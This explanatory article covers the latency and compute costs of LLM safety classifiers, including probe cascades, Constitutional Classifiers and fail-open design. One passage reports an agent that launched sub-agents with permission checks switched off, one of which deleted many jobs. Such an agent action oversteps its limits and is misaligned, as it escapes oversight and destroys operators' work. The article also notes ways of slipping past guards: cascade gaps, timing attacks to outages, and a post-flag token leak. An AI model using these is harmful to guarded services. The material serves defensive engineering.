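If the input classifier has to finish before the guarded model starts, users wait for the whole check. The software can instead start both models together and hold back the first words until the guard has decided. The added wait is then

the guard's time − the time until the guarded model's first words

or zero if this is negative. A guard that takes 60 ms adds no wait to a model that needs 300 ms to produce its first word. If the guard takes 1.5 seconds, users wait an extra 1.2 seconds. The price of running both together is that the guarded model does some unnecessary work on requests that the guard later blocks.

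SelfDefend works in this way. Wang and colleagues found that SelfDefend and Llama Guard both added negligible delay on harmless prompts. Most of the other defences added no more than about half a second. Some input classifiers reduced the average response time against jailbreaks, because a blocked request needs no answer.

Running the models side by side takes enough hardware for both. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) shows this in an extreme case, where the models work on text that stays encrypted. Llama Guard ran on a second GPU and added no delay, because it always finished before the guarded model had completed its 200-token answer, but it needed about 140 GiB of extra memory. When the two models shared the same encrypted data, they needed almost no extra memory, but the system could handle only eight requests at a time instead of sixteen.

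The zero delay in that test refers to when the complete answer is ready. In a chatbot that displays text as the model writes it, a guard could delay the first words even if it finishes before the model writes the last ones. Operators of such products should measure the time to the first words as well as the time to the complete answer.

### When an output check holds text back

Operators can often hide the time that input checks take, as Artificial Analysis notes, but output checks may require them to hold text back. Wang and colleagues found that a guard model always added more delay when placed after the guarded model than when placed before it.

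Yu and colleagues compared three ways to check an answer. They replayed answers averaging 160 tokens, divided into 16 pieces, with a guard that takes 36 ms per check. For a model that writes 40 tokens per second, their figures give the times below, excluding the time the model takes to read the request.

| Method | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.03 s | 4.00 s |
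| One check at the end | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
| Pause after each piece for a check | 0.29 s | 4.58 s |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 0.29 s | 4.04 s |

Both the single check and the overlapping checks add 36 ms to the total, but with the single check users see nothing for four seconds. Overlapping adds so little delay because the guard checks each piece in 36 ms, while the model takes 250 ms to write one. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in 31 ms, so the guard falls slightly behind each time and the total added delay grows to 102.5 ms. These timings are simulated and assume every check takes the same time. On a busy server, some checks would have to queue.

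A guard that scores every token has much less time for each check. Kavumba and colleagues divided each streaming guard's time per decision by the time the guarded model takes to write a token, so a guard keeps up if its ratio is below 1. The guards took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, which gave ratios of 0.24 to 0.97 with an 8B model and 0.02 to 0.10 with a 70B model. At 0.97, even a small slowdown could make the guard fall behind, so a guard that keeps up with a large model may not keep up with a small one.

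When a guard scores many streams at once, dividing the time per step by the number of streams understates the delay. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 ms per token per stream on an H100 with 64 streams, which is 23.7 ms divided by 64. The GPU scores one token from every stream in each step, so each stream waits the full 23.7 ms for its score. The 0.37 ms figure is useful for working out how much traffic one GPU can handle, about 2,700 tokens per second. Whether the guard keeps up depends on the 23.7 ms delay, which limits each stream to about 42 tokens per second.

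With a single stream, a step still takes 22.2 ms. If that guard scored every token from a model that writes one every 10 ms, it would be about six seconds behind after 500 tokens. The developers say the guard spends most of the 22 ms starting GPU operations rather than calculating, and that a standard optimisation they hadn't applied would shorten the step considerably. Scoring several tokens in one step would also help, if the software holds them back until the score arrives.

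### What written reasoning adds

A model can read all the tokens of a text in parallel, but it has to write one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU fetches all the weights in use from its memory. An 8B model at 16 bits has 16 GB of weights, and an H100 can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 ms. Writing 300 tokens of reasoning therefore adds at least 1.4 seconds. Reading a 1,000-token exchange takes the same model about 30 ms if the GPU reaches half its maximum computing speed.

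The measurements support this. GuardReasoner was the slowest defence Wang and colleagues tested. They write that the version that reads requests was the slowest, but their ranking gives the lowest speed score to the version that checks answers. Vicuna's times on the V100 show the same effect, with half a second for a yes or no and over five seconds for a full answer.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* lists only 26 to 36 ms per input for GuardReasoner, which seems to contradict these results. The figure is probably an average over many inputs processed together, so it measures the GPU's throughput rather than how long a user waits. In 36 ms, an 8B model could write only about seven tokens, which isn't enough for an explanation.

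If an input classifier reasons, the delay goes unnoticed only if the guarded model is also slow to show its first words, perhaps because it reasons first too. Reasoning after every sentence of output would be impractical, because 1.4 seconds for each of the 16 pieces in the example above would add up to over 22 seconds.

### Slow requests behind a good average

A guard with a low average delay can still be slow on some requests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small guard that turns a prompt into a list of numbers and passes them to a simple classifier. On a T4, an inexpensive data-centre GPU, one version had a median delay of 41 ms and a mean of 53 ms, but its 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of requests finish) was 326 ms. With only 100 prompts tested, that last figure depends on the slowest one or two. Still, a user who sends 50 messages a day would often have one among the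 slowest 1%, so an operator who plans for the average will underestimate how often users notice the guard. Measuring the 99th percentile reliably takes thousands of requests at the load the product will face.

### A phone, one GPU and a large service

On a phone, the models share memory with the operating system and every open app. If the phone has 8 GB, an 8B guard at 4 bits would take half of it before the guarded model is loaded. A 1B guard at 4 bits takes about 0.5 GB, which is more realistic. The KV cache is a smaller problem because a phone usually handles one conversation at a time.

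A guard that fits in memory may still be too slow. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, guard models with 1B to 9B parameters take on the order of seconds on ordinary processors without a GPU. Many phones have chips designed to run AI models, so developers should test speed on the actual device. The fine-tuned DeBERTa that Zizzo and colleagues tested is a sensible first candidate because it is small and had high recall.

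When both models share one GPU, memory is usually the first limit. On a 24 GB card, an 8B guarded model at 16 bits leaves 8 GB free. An 8B guard at 16 bits doesn't fit in that space, but a 4-bit version does and leaves about 4 GB for caches and working space, enough for perhaps three conversations of 8,192 tokens. An 80 GB card can hold both models at 16 bits, but the guard reduces the space left for caches from 64 GB to 48 GB, so the system can hold a quarter fewer long conversations at once.

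The two models also share a processor, so running the input check alongside the guarded model slows that model down and adds some delay. This hardly matters for a small team, since even the old V100 checked 7.6 prompts per second with Llama Guard 2.

A large service can put the guard on its own GPUs and let many servers share it. If ten servers each run a 70B model at 16 bits, one shared 8B guard adds about 1% to the total memory for weights, compared with 11% if every server had its own copy. Sharing doesn't reduce the computation, though, because the guard must still process every exchange. As traffic grows, the service needs more copies of the guard.

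Pal and colleagues report that Uber shares the 30B model described above among all the agents it guards, and gives the model each agent's own rules along with the text. The model writes one token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is instructions and policy that don't change between requests, so the software keeps the KV cache for that part and the model processes only the rest. The software rejects prompts over a maximum length, 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the GPU. An operator who copies this design should count any harmless prompts rejected this way as false positives.

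On one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the median delay rose from 19 ms at 5 requests per second to 25 ms at 50. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms, passing 100 ms at 30 requests per second. These times exclude network delay between the guard and the servers that use it. The medians are much shorter than the 95 ms that the same paper gives for this model in its comparison of candidates, presumably because the serving conditions were different.

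The delay limit affects how much hardware a service has to buy. A service with 1,000 exchanges per second that checks both the request and the answer makes 2,000 calls per second to the guard model. If each accelerator handles 50 calls per second, the service needs 40 accelerators. To keep 99% of calls under 100 ms, each accelerator would have to handle fewer than 30 calls per second, and the service would need about 70.

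## Reducing the cost: smaller guards, shared computation and cascades

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation of the model they guarded. By January 2026 the company had a version that added about 1%, by a rough conversion explained below. It did this mainly by running a classifier that needs almost no extra computation on all traffic, and a more demanding one on only a small share. That design needs access to the guarded model's internals, which a business that rents its model from another company doesn't have. Such a business can still make the guard smaller.

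### Quantization and pruning

Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, is the quickest way to make a guard smaller because it needs no training. But rounding the parameters shifts the guard's scores slightly, so items near the threshold can cross it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) quantized a 0.5B guard to 8 bits and kept the threshold at 0.5. Its average F1 over seven categories of harm fell from 0.503 to 0.467. They suspect that borderline items account for the drop, so operators should choose the threshold again after quantizing a guard.

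Pruning removes parts of a model that it can do without. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta presented in 2024, combines pruning with 4-bit weights. The guard outputs only "safe", "unsafe" and category numbers, so its output layer doesn't need to score all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Meta kept only the outputs for the few tokens the guard uses, and also removed some of the other layers. The pruned guard takes about 440 MB and starts its verdict within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone's processor, with moderation scores close to those of the unpruned version. Users would still notice the delay if the guarded model answers quickly.

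### Training a small guard to copy a large one

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large model's labels. Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 public prompts and trained several small models on the labels. They then tested all the models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that Llama Guard had not labelled.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | Median time on a desktop processor |
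|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (8-bit version) |
| DistilBERT | 0.066B | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, caught slightly more harmful prompts than BERT but flagged twice as many harmless ones. These results don't show which is better, because each model used a threshold of 0.5 and a higher one would lower both of DistilBERT's figures. The classifiers that needed the least computation flagged more harmless prompts. One that only counts words and short strings of letters answered in about a millisecond but flagged 25.2% of them.

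The comparison may overstate how well the small models perform, because the harmless test prompts came from some of the same datasets as their training prompts. All the prompts were in English, and the seven categories don't include jailbreaks.

Rare harms need extra weight in training because a small model can achieve a low error by never predicting them. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty for missing a category by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a limit of 12. Self-harm, which only about 1,300 of the prompts concerned, got a weight of about 8.6. When they trained one of the smallest models without this weighting, its recall fell from 49% to 26%.

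A small model also inherits its teacher's mistakes. Llama Guard labelled as "safe" about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers noticed these errors because they knew where the prompts came from, but they couldn't check most of the data this way.

### Classifiers that count words

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the kind of classifier that needs the least computation works. Its classifiers run on a CPU alone. They represent a prompt by its words or letter sequences, giving more weight to those that are rare in other prompts. A simple learned rule then turns these weights into a verdict. One such rule, a support vector machine (SVM), adds up a score for each word, while another, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees.

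The researchers pooled nine public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. In one test, they mixed all nine and held out random prompts. In the other, they trained on four collections and tested on the remaining five. The SVM in the table uses only words.

| Classifier | Hardware | Recall, familiar collections | Recall, new collections | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
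| SVM | Processor | 95.5% | 27.0% | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | Processor | 95.9% | 26.0% | 49 ms | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa | GPU | 95.5% | 47.9% | 28 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2B | GPU | 97.1% | 66.5% | 49 ms | $13.54 |

The four classifiers perform almost equally well on familiar datasets, and the SVM costs an eightieth as much as Gemma. But the word-based classifiers miss nearly three-quarters of the harmful prompts in new datasets. Zizzo and colleagues found a smaller drop for their random forest, from 61.8% to 39.6%.

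The five new collections are mostly lists of plainly worded harmful requests, while the training data contained many long jailbreaks with role-playing instructions. A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of those instructions finds little of it in a plain request for malware. The language models also lost recall, but less, presumably because they had already learned in earlier training which words have related meanings.

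Majhi and colleagues report that another small model, Mamba-130M, had a recall of 97.5% on the new collections, but its training data seems to have included prompts from them. Training LightGBM on a mixture that included such prompts raised its F1 on the same test from 0.41 to 0.99. Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. A similar difference in training data probably explains why LightGBM beat Gemma on text with altered spelling in the paper. A LightGBM model in the appendix, apparently trained only on clean text, scored 0.35 on the altered text.

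The prices are estimates too. Majhi and colleagues timed the GPU models on an A100 but used the rental price of a cheaper machine. They also sent one prompt at a time, whereas a busy service would process many together. The SVM's advantage is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

A model with few parameters can still be slow on a CPU. Mamba-130M took 24 ms on a GPU but 1.7 seconds on a CPU, because its software fell back to a slow method there. An operator should time the exact model and software before buying hardware for it.

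### Sharing the guarded model

A guard can reuse what the guarded model has already learned about language. LoRA-Guard, a design from 2024, adds small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to the guarded model. The model works as a classifier when the software switches the adapters on, and answers users exactly as before when they are off.

The adapters are small because each one stores the changes to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A square weight matrix of width *d* contains *d*² numbers, while an adapter of rank *r* adds only 2 × *d* × *r*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

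LoRA-Guard saves memory but not computation. The adapters change the model's intermediate results, so the guard can't reuse the KV cache from the conversation and has to process the text again with the full model. If the guarded model is 70B, this takes almost nine times as much computation as a separate 8B guard would. The design makes more sense on a phone, where memory is scarce and the guarded model is small.

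ShieldHead, from 2025, avoids having a separate guard process the text again. It attaches a small classifier to the guarded model's last layer and scores each token from the model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes as it processes text.

A linear probe is simpler still. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

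score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here *h*₁ to *h*_d are the activations for one token, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ is the sigmoid function. A probe that reads all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, each 4,096 numbers wide, needs 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 operations per token. An 8B guard needs about 16 billion, or 61,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's comparison of shared and separate guards

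*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes and retrained layers with separate classifiers of different sizes. Each was meant to detect requests about biological weapons from the user's prompt alone. The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

One method copies the guarded model's last layer and retrains the copy to output "harmful" or "not". The original last layer is unchanged, and the earlier layers run only once to supply both. Anthropic did not publish details of its models, so some of the overhead figures below are only illustrative.

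| Classifier | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, large | 25% | Reference |
| One retrained layer | About 4% (illustrative) | Equal to the large classifier or slightly better |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the small and medium classifiers |
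| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The medium and small separate classifiers add 9% and 2% to compute. A probe can therefore match a separate guard that adds about 2%, with almost no added compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

Averaging the activations over a whole prompt works badly because a short dangerous passage almost disappears in a long text. The moving average solves this by giving the latest token half the weight and everything before it the other half:

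averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁

The prompt's final score is the highest average reached at any point. After a run of zeros, five harmful tokens in a row that each score 1 raise the average to 0.97, however long the prompt is.

The test measured detection across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so it avoided much of the problem with AUROC that Tehabsim and colleagues found. But nobody had attacked these classifiers directly, since the test's 2,500 human-written attacks came from people trying to beat other classifiers on other models. Probes might do worse against someone targeting them, because a prompt that manipulates the guarded model also changes the activations that the probe reads.

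A probe is also tied to one model, so an operator who replaces that model has to train a new probe and set its threshold again. This takes little effort for a company with the training data and access to activations, but customers who use a model through an API usually can't do it.

### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, a cheap first stage reads everything and escalates only suspicious items to an expensive second stage. Suppose the stages cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange and the first escalates a fraction *f*. For *N* exchanges, the first stage costs *N* × *c*₁ and the second costs *f* × *N* × *c*₂. Dividing the total by *N* gives

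cost per exchange = c₁ + f × c₂

If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of exchanges, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.433 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. Halving the escalated fraction would reduce the total only to 0.383, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce it to 0.267. This is why a probe makes a good first stage. If its relative compute, *c*₁, is almost zero and it escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the total falls to about 0.055.

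A cascade doesn't save memory in the same way, because the second model has to stay loaded even when idle. With an 8B second stage at 16 bits and a first stage a third of that size, the weights take about 21 GB instead of 16 GB. A large service can run fewer copies of the second stage, since that stage handles only a tenth of the traffic, but an operator with one GPU still needs a full copy. Escalated items also take longer, because they go through both stages.

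The first stage of a cascade can raise more false alarms than an ordinary guard because escalating an exchange only sends it to the second stage and doesn't block it. But the second stage never checks the harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 95%.

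A cascade can miss many harmful prompts if an early stage wrongly clears them, as happened in one built by Majhi and colleagues. It ran a filter of fixed text patterns, then LightGBM, then Mamba. LightGBM passed a prompt to Mamba only if it scored the prompt between 0.35 and 0.65, and classified the rest itself. On the new collections, the first two stages alone missed 2,307 of 3,196 harmful prompts. Adding Mamba caught 397 of these. Most of the other 1,910 had received low scores from LightGBM, so they never reached Mamba. When Mamba was run on every prompt, it missed only 2.5% of the harmful ones.

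Lightweight filters can also worsen results on familiar data if their decisions are final. LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968 on this data, but putting the pattern filter in front lowered it to 0.909. The filter made the final decision on 18% of the prompts, presumably with more mistakes than LightGBM would have made.

In the 2025 comparison at Anthropic, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed some harmless items that the second would have flagged. An attacker may reverse this advantage, though, because a prompt that fools the weaker first stage never reaches the stronger second one.

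OpenAI has used a first stage that looks for a topic instead of an attack. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether content relates to biology, and only related content passes to the next stage. This should make it harder to get past the first stage by disguising a request's purpose, but it also escalates harmless questions from biology students.

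### Four generations of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, followed this path from separate guards to a probe cascade. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

1. **The previous generation.** An input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku read requests, and a smaller output classifier read answers.
2. **One exchange classifier.** The Haiku classifier read answers together with their requests. It cost 50% more because the larger model now had to read the answers as well.
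3. **A cascade of two exchange classifiers.** The second stage came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third of its size. The first escalated about 10% of traffic.
4. **A probe cascade.** A linear probe read the guarded model's activations and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5.

In the results table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

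| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Estimated share of the guarded model's computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
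| Probe cascade | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade probably uses close to 1% of the guarded model's computation. The 3.5% figure is relative to the rebuilt previous generation, not the guarded model. Multiplying it by the 23.7% from the first paper gives about 0.8% of the guarded model's computation. This assumes that the rebuilt version used the same share of its guarded model's computation as the original did. The guarded models changed between the systems, so the estimate could be somewhat off.

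The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier would have cut computation threefold on its own, so cascading accounts for a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives for these rounded figures. The formula is more accurate for the next step, where it predicts a 7.9-fold reduction, from 0.433 to 0.055, and the researchers report a reduction of roughly eightfold.

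### How the probe learns when to raise an alarm

The probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model and gives each new token a raw score, called a logit. Two changes to its training made it much better at catching jailbreaks.

The first is smoothing. Training uses the average logit over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd token can't cause an alarm. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one jumps to 10, the average is about −2.2, which still counts as harmless. In use, the software replaces this with a moving average that requires storing only one number per conversation instead of 16.

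The second change deals with the problem that every token inherits the label of the complete exchange, even if the harm comes only at the end. The loss gives each position *t* a weight that grows with its smoothed logit *z*ₜ:

weightₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions)

loss = sum over all positions of weightₜ × BCE(y, σ(zₜ))

BCE is the same penalty as in the streaming output classifier, and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

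If the first half of the positions in a harmful exchange have a logit of −3 and the second half have 3, the first half receives only 0.25% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. If a harmless exchange has 99 positions at −3 and a single false alarm at 3, that one position gets 80% of the weight, so training strongly discourages the false alarm.

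The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attacks they hadn't used for training. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5. When trained with smoothing and weighting, it also did better than a probe trained with Sharma and colleagues' loss, which gradually switches to the highest score so far. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a serious drawback for a guard that could block them by itself.

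In the final system the probe never decides an escalated exchange alone. The software combines its logit with that of the Haiku 4.5 classifier:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Combining the probe with the classifier caught more jailbreaks than either did alone, and more than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than the two classifiers did, perhaps because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, but this probably matters little because equal weights worked nearly as well.

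*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, notes that Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month. This suggests that the design is practical, but not that both companies' versions resist attackers equally well.

### How robust the cheap system is

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of them found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unrestricted model. Testers had found four in the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each.

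The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, we would expect fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't show that it is safer. Together, though, the three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. That is reasonable evidence that reading the request and answer together helped, and that the later reductions in computation didn't undo the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers changed half of the questions and raised the rewards along the way.

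Some attacks that beat the previous generation also made the guarded model less capable. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The large gap between these scores suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce capability less.

Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools. Later results from Anthropic suggest that automation helps attackers a great deal. In 2026, Anthropic's automated attack system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. It took one to two days, compared with weeks to months for the bounty programmes. The 1,736 hours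 of human testing may therefore be weak evidence of how well the cascade would resist an attacker with good tools.

### Two refusal rates for the same generation

Sharma and colleagues found that adding their classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The table gives a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the previous generation, which Cunningham and colleagues measured during the first week of using their own version of the design. That version guarded a newer model, also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap, but differences in traffic, training and thresholds could all contribute.

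Their paper compares 0.38% with the 0.05% that the probe cascade would have refused during a month in shadow mode. The fall from 0.073% to 0.05% is much smaller, but it is a fairer measure of progress. The probe cascade also refused slightly more than the two systems before it, so its main achievement is that it needs less computation.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic introduced a method in October 2026 that needs no separate guard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers, telling it to assess the conversation. Claude then writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

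The method adds little computation because the conversation is already in the KV cache. The guarded model processes only the instruction and its own short assessment, while a separate guard has to read its policy and the whole exchange. If a request and answer add 2,000 tokens and the assessment takes 30, the extra computation is about 1.5%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a measured figure of under 2% on real traffic in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026). Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

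On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both models miss.

Detection depends heavily on the size of the model. 凤凰网 reports that among four models Anthropic tested, recall at the same false positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Operators of small models would therefore gain little from the method, even though they have the least computation to spare for a separate guard.

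The larger models also handled unfamiliar harms well, while the word-based classifiers failed on them. Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by a stronger model, then rewarded it for correct format, categories and priorities. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell.

Self-assessment works much less well for blocking attacks in real time. In Anthropic's test, it reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it passes, and the model makes its assessment right after reading text meant to manipulate it. A 1% false positive rate would also be too high for blocking.

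Anthropic therefore uses the assessments to find misuse after it has happened. Each night its software groups the flags by organisation and passes accounts with several serious flags in a day to the safety team. Attackers don't learn which message was flagged, and one false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Anthropic used the flags to find one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

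## Running two models as one system, and how it fails

Even a perfectly accurate guard model provides no protection if the surrounding software never sends it the text or ignores its output. Anthropic has described two such failures. In one, users could keep reading an answer after the guard had flagged it. In the other, the guard didn't run on part of the company's traffic for eleven months.

### What a guard adds to a service

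| Added part | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | An update changes its scores, or some servers keep the old version | The flag rate jumps on the day of the update, or the same text gets different verdicts |
| A policy text | Someone edits the policy, but the guard learned the old one | Reviewers overturn more flags in one category |
| A threshold | The operator keeps the old number after changing the guard | More missed attacks or more complaints, though nobody touched the threshold |
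| Logs | The software records blocks but not errors or skipped checks | Nothing shows until someone compares the logs with the traffic |
| A rule for a slow or absent guard | Nobody chose it deliberately | A wave of refusals, or no visible sign at all |
| A path for appeals | Complaints reach people who can't change the guard | The same users get blocked again and again |

The guard needs its own update schedule. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic planned to fix many newly found jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, and allowed weeks to months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence. An operator can respond within days only if it can replace the guard without replacing the guarded model. Each new version of the guard also needs a new threshold.

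If a guard reads its policy with every request, a mistaken edit to that policy takes effect immediately. A guard trained on its policy keeps applying the old version until someone retrains it, so a company can have one policy on its website, another in its reviewers' handbook and a third in the guard.

Missing logs matter most after something has gone wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged. The employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to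 confirm this.

Failures in the appeals process are harder to notice. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described software that transcribes psychotherapy sessions for licensed clinicians. Microsoft's filter blocked transcripts that the clinicians had to document. Support staff said they had forwarded the request for an exemption, but Müller saw no change. A useful appeals process gives each block a reference number, stores the guard's version and score with it, and sends the appeal to someone who can change a threshold or grant an exemption.

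Exemptions add risk because they let some traffic bypass the guard. Anthropic vets each organisation by hand before exempting it, and pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

### When the guard doesn't answer

If the guard crashes, takes too long or hits a usage limit, the software can block the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open). *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (tianpan.co, 2026) says that most teams discover during an outage which one their system does.

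Products differ in what they do by default when the guard fails. Penserai's *LLM guardrails* describes a gateway (software that passes requests on to models) that blocks when the guard times out, returns an error or gives an unreadable verdict. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library that lets the request continue unless the developer switches on a strict mode. The documentation of Fiddler, which sells guards and monitoring, lists two separate settings with opposite defaults. The gateway blocks the request if it can't reach the guard, but lets it through if a check inside the guard fails or times out. An operator who reads about only the first setting would think the system blocks requests whenever the guard fails.

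The case for letting requests through when the guard is down rests mostly on the numbers. Take the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with a guard that catches 90 and flags about 500 harmless ones. Suppose the guard is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. Failing closed blocks the roughly 1,000 exchanges that arrive during the outages, nearly all of them harmless, which triples the number of harmless exchanges blocked. Failing open lets those 1,000 through unchecked, and on average they contain 0.09 harmful exchanges that the guard would have caught, compared with the ten it already misses.

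But the calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at random, and attackers can wait for an outage or cause one. A person who needs a series of detailed answers about a weapon could get them all in 43 minutes. If even one such case would be intolerable, the service should fail closed, at least for the topics concerned. A chatbot whose guard only filters insults can fail open, save the unchecked exchanges and check them once the guard is running again.

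The software should block a message when it can't read the guard model's verdict, even if it lets messages through after every other kind of guard failure. An attacker may be able to cause an unreadable verdict far more easily than an outage.

A slow guard can do as much harm as one that has failed. At Uber, the slowest 1% of guard calls took over 104 ms at 50 requests per second. If the system let requests through whenever the guard took longer than 100 ms, more than 1% of traffic would go unchecked even when everything seemed to be working. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) warns that operators usually give the guard much less capacity than the main model, so the guard is the first to fall behind when traffic rises. It recommends running load tests with the guard on.

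Failing open is also hard to notice. Mend's library doesn't count a failed check as a safety violation, which is correct, but a chart of violations would show none if every check failed. Microsoft tells developers to check every response for an error in the filter's result, because a normal-looking answer may not have been filtered.

TrueFoundry, another gateway maker, suggests introducing a guard in three stages. At first, the guard only logs. In the second stage, it blocks violations, but requests still go through if the guard fails. Where the operator needs strict compliance, a third stage also blocks requests when the guard fails. Many services will want to stay at the second stage, but somebody should make that decision and write it down.

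### 128 tokens after the flag

In the bounty programme for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the flag.

In English, 128 tokens is roughly 100 words, and they come just after the answer has become dangerous enough to flag. For an attacker who asks about one step at a time, 100 words might be enough.

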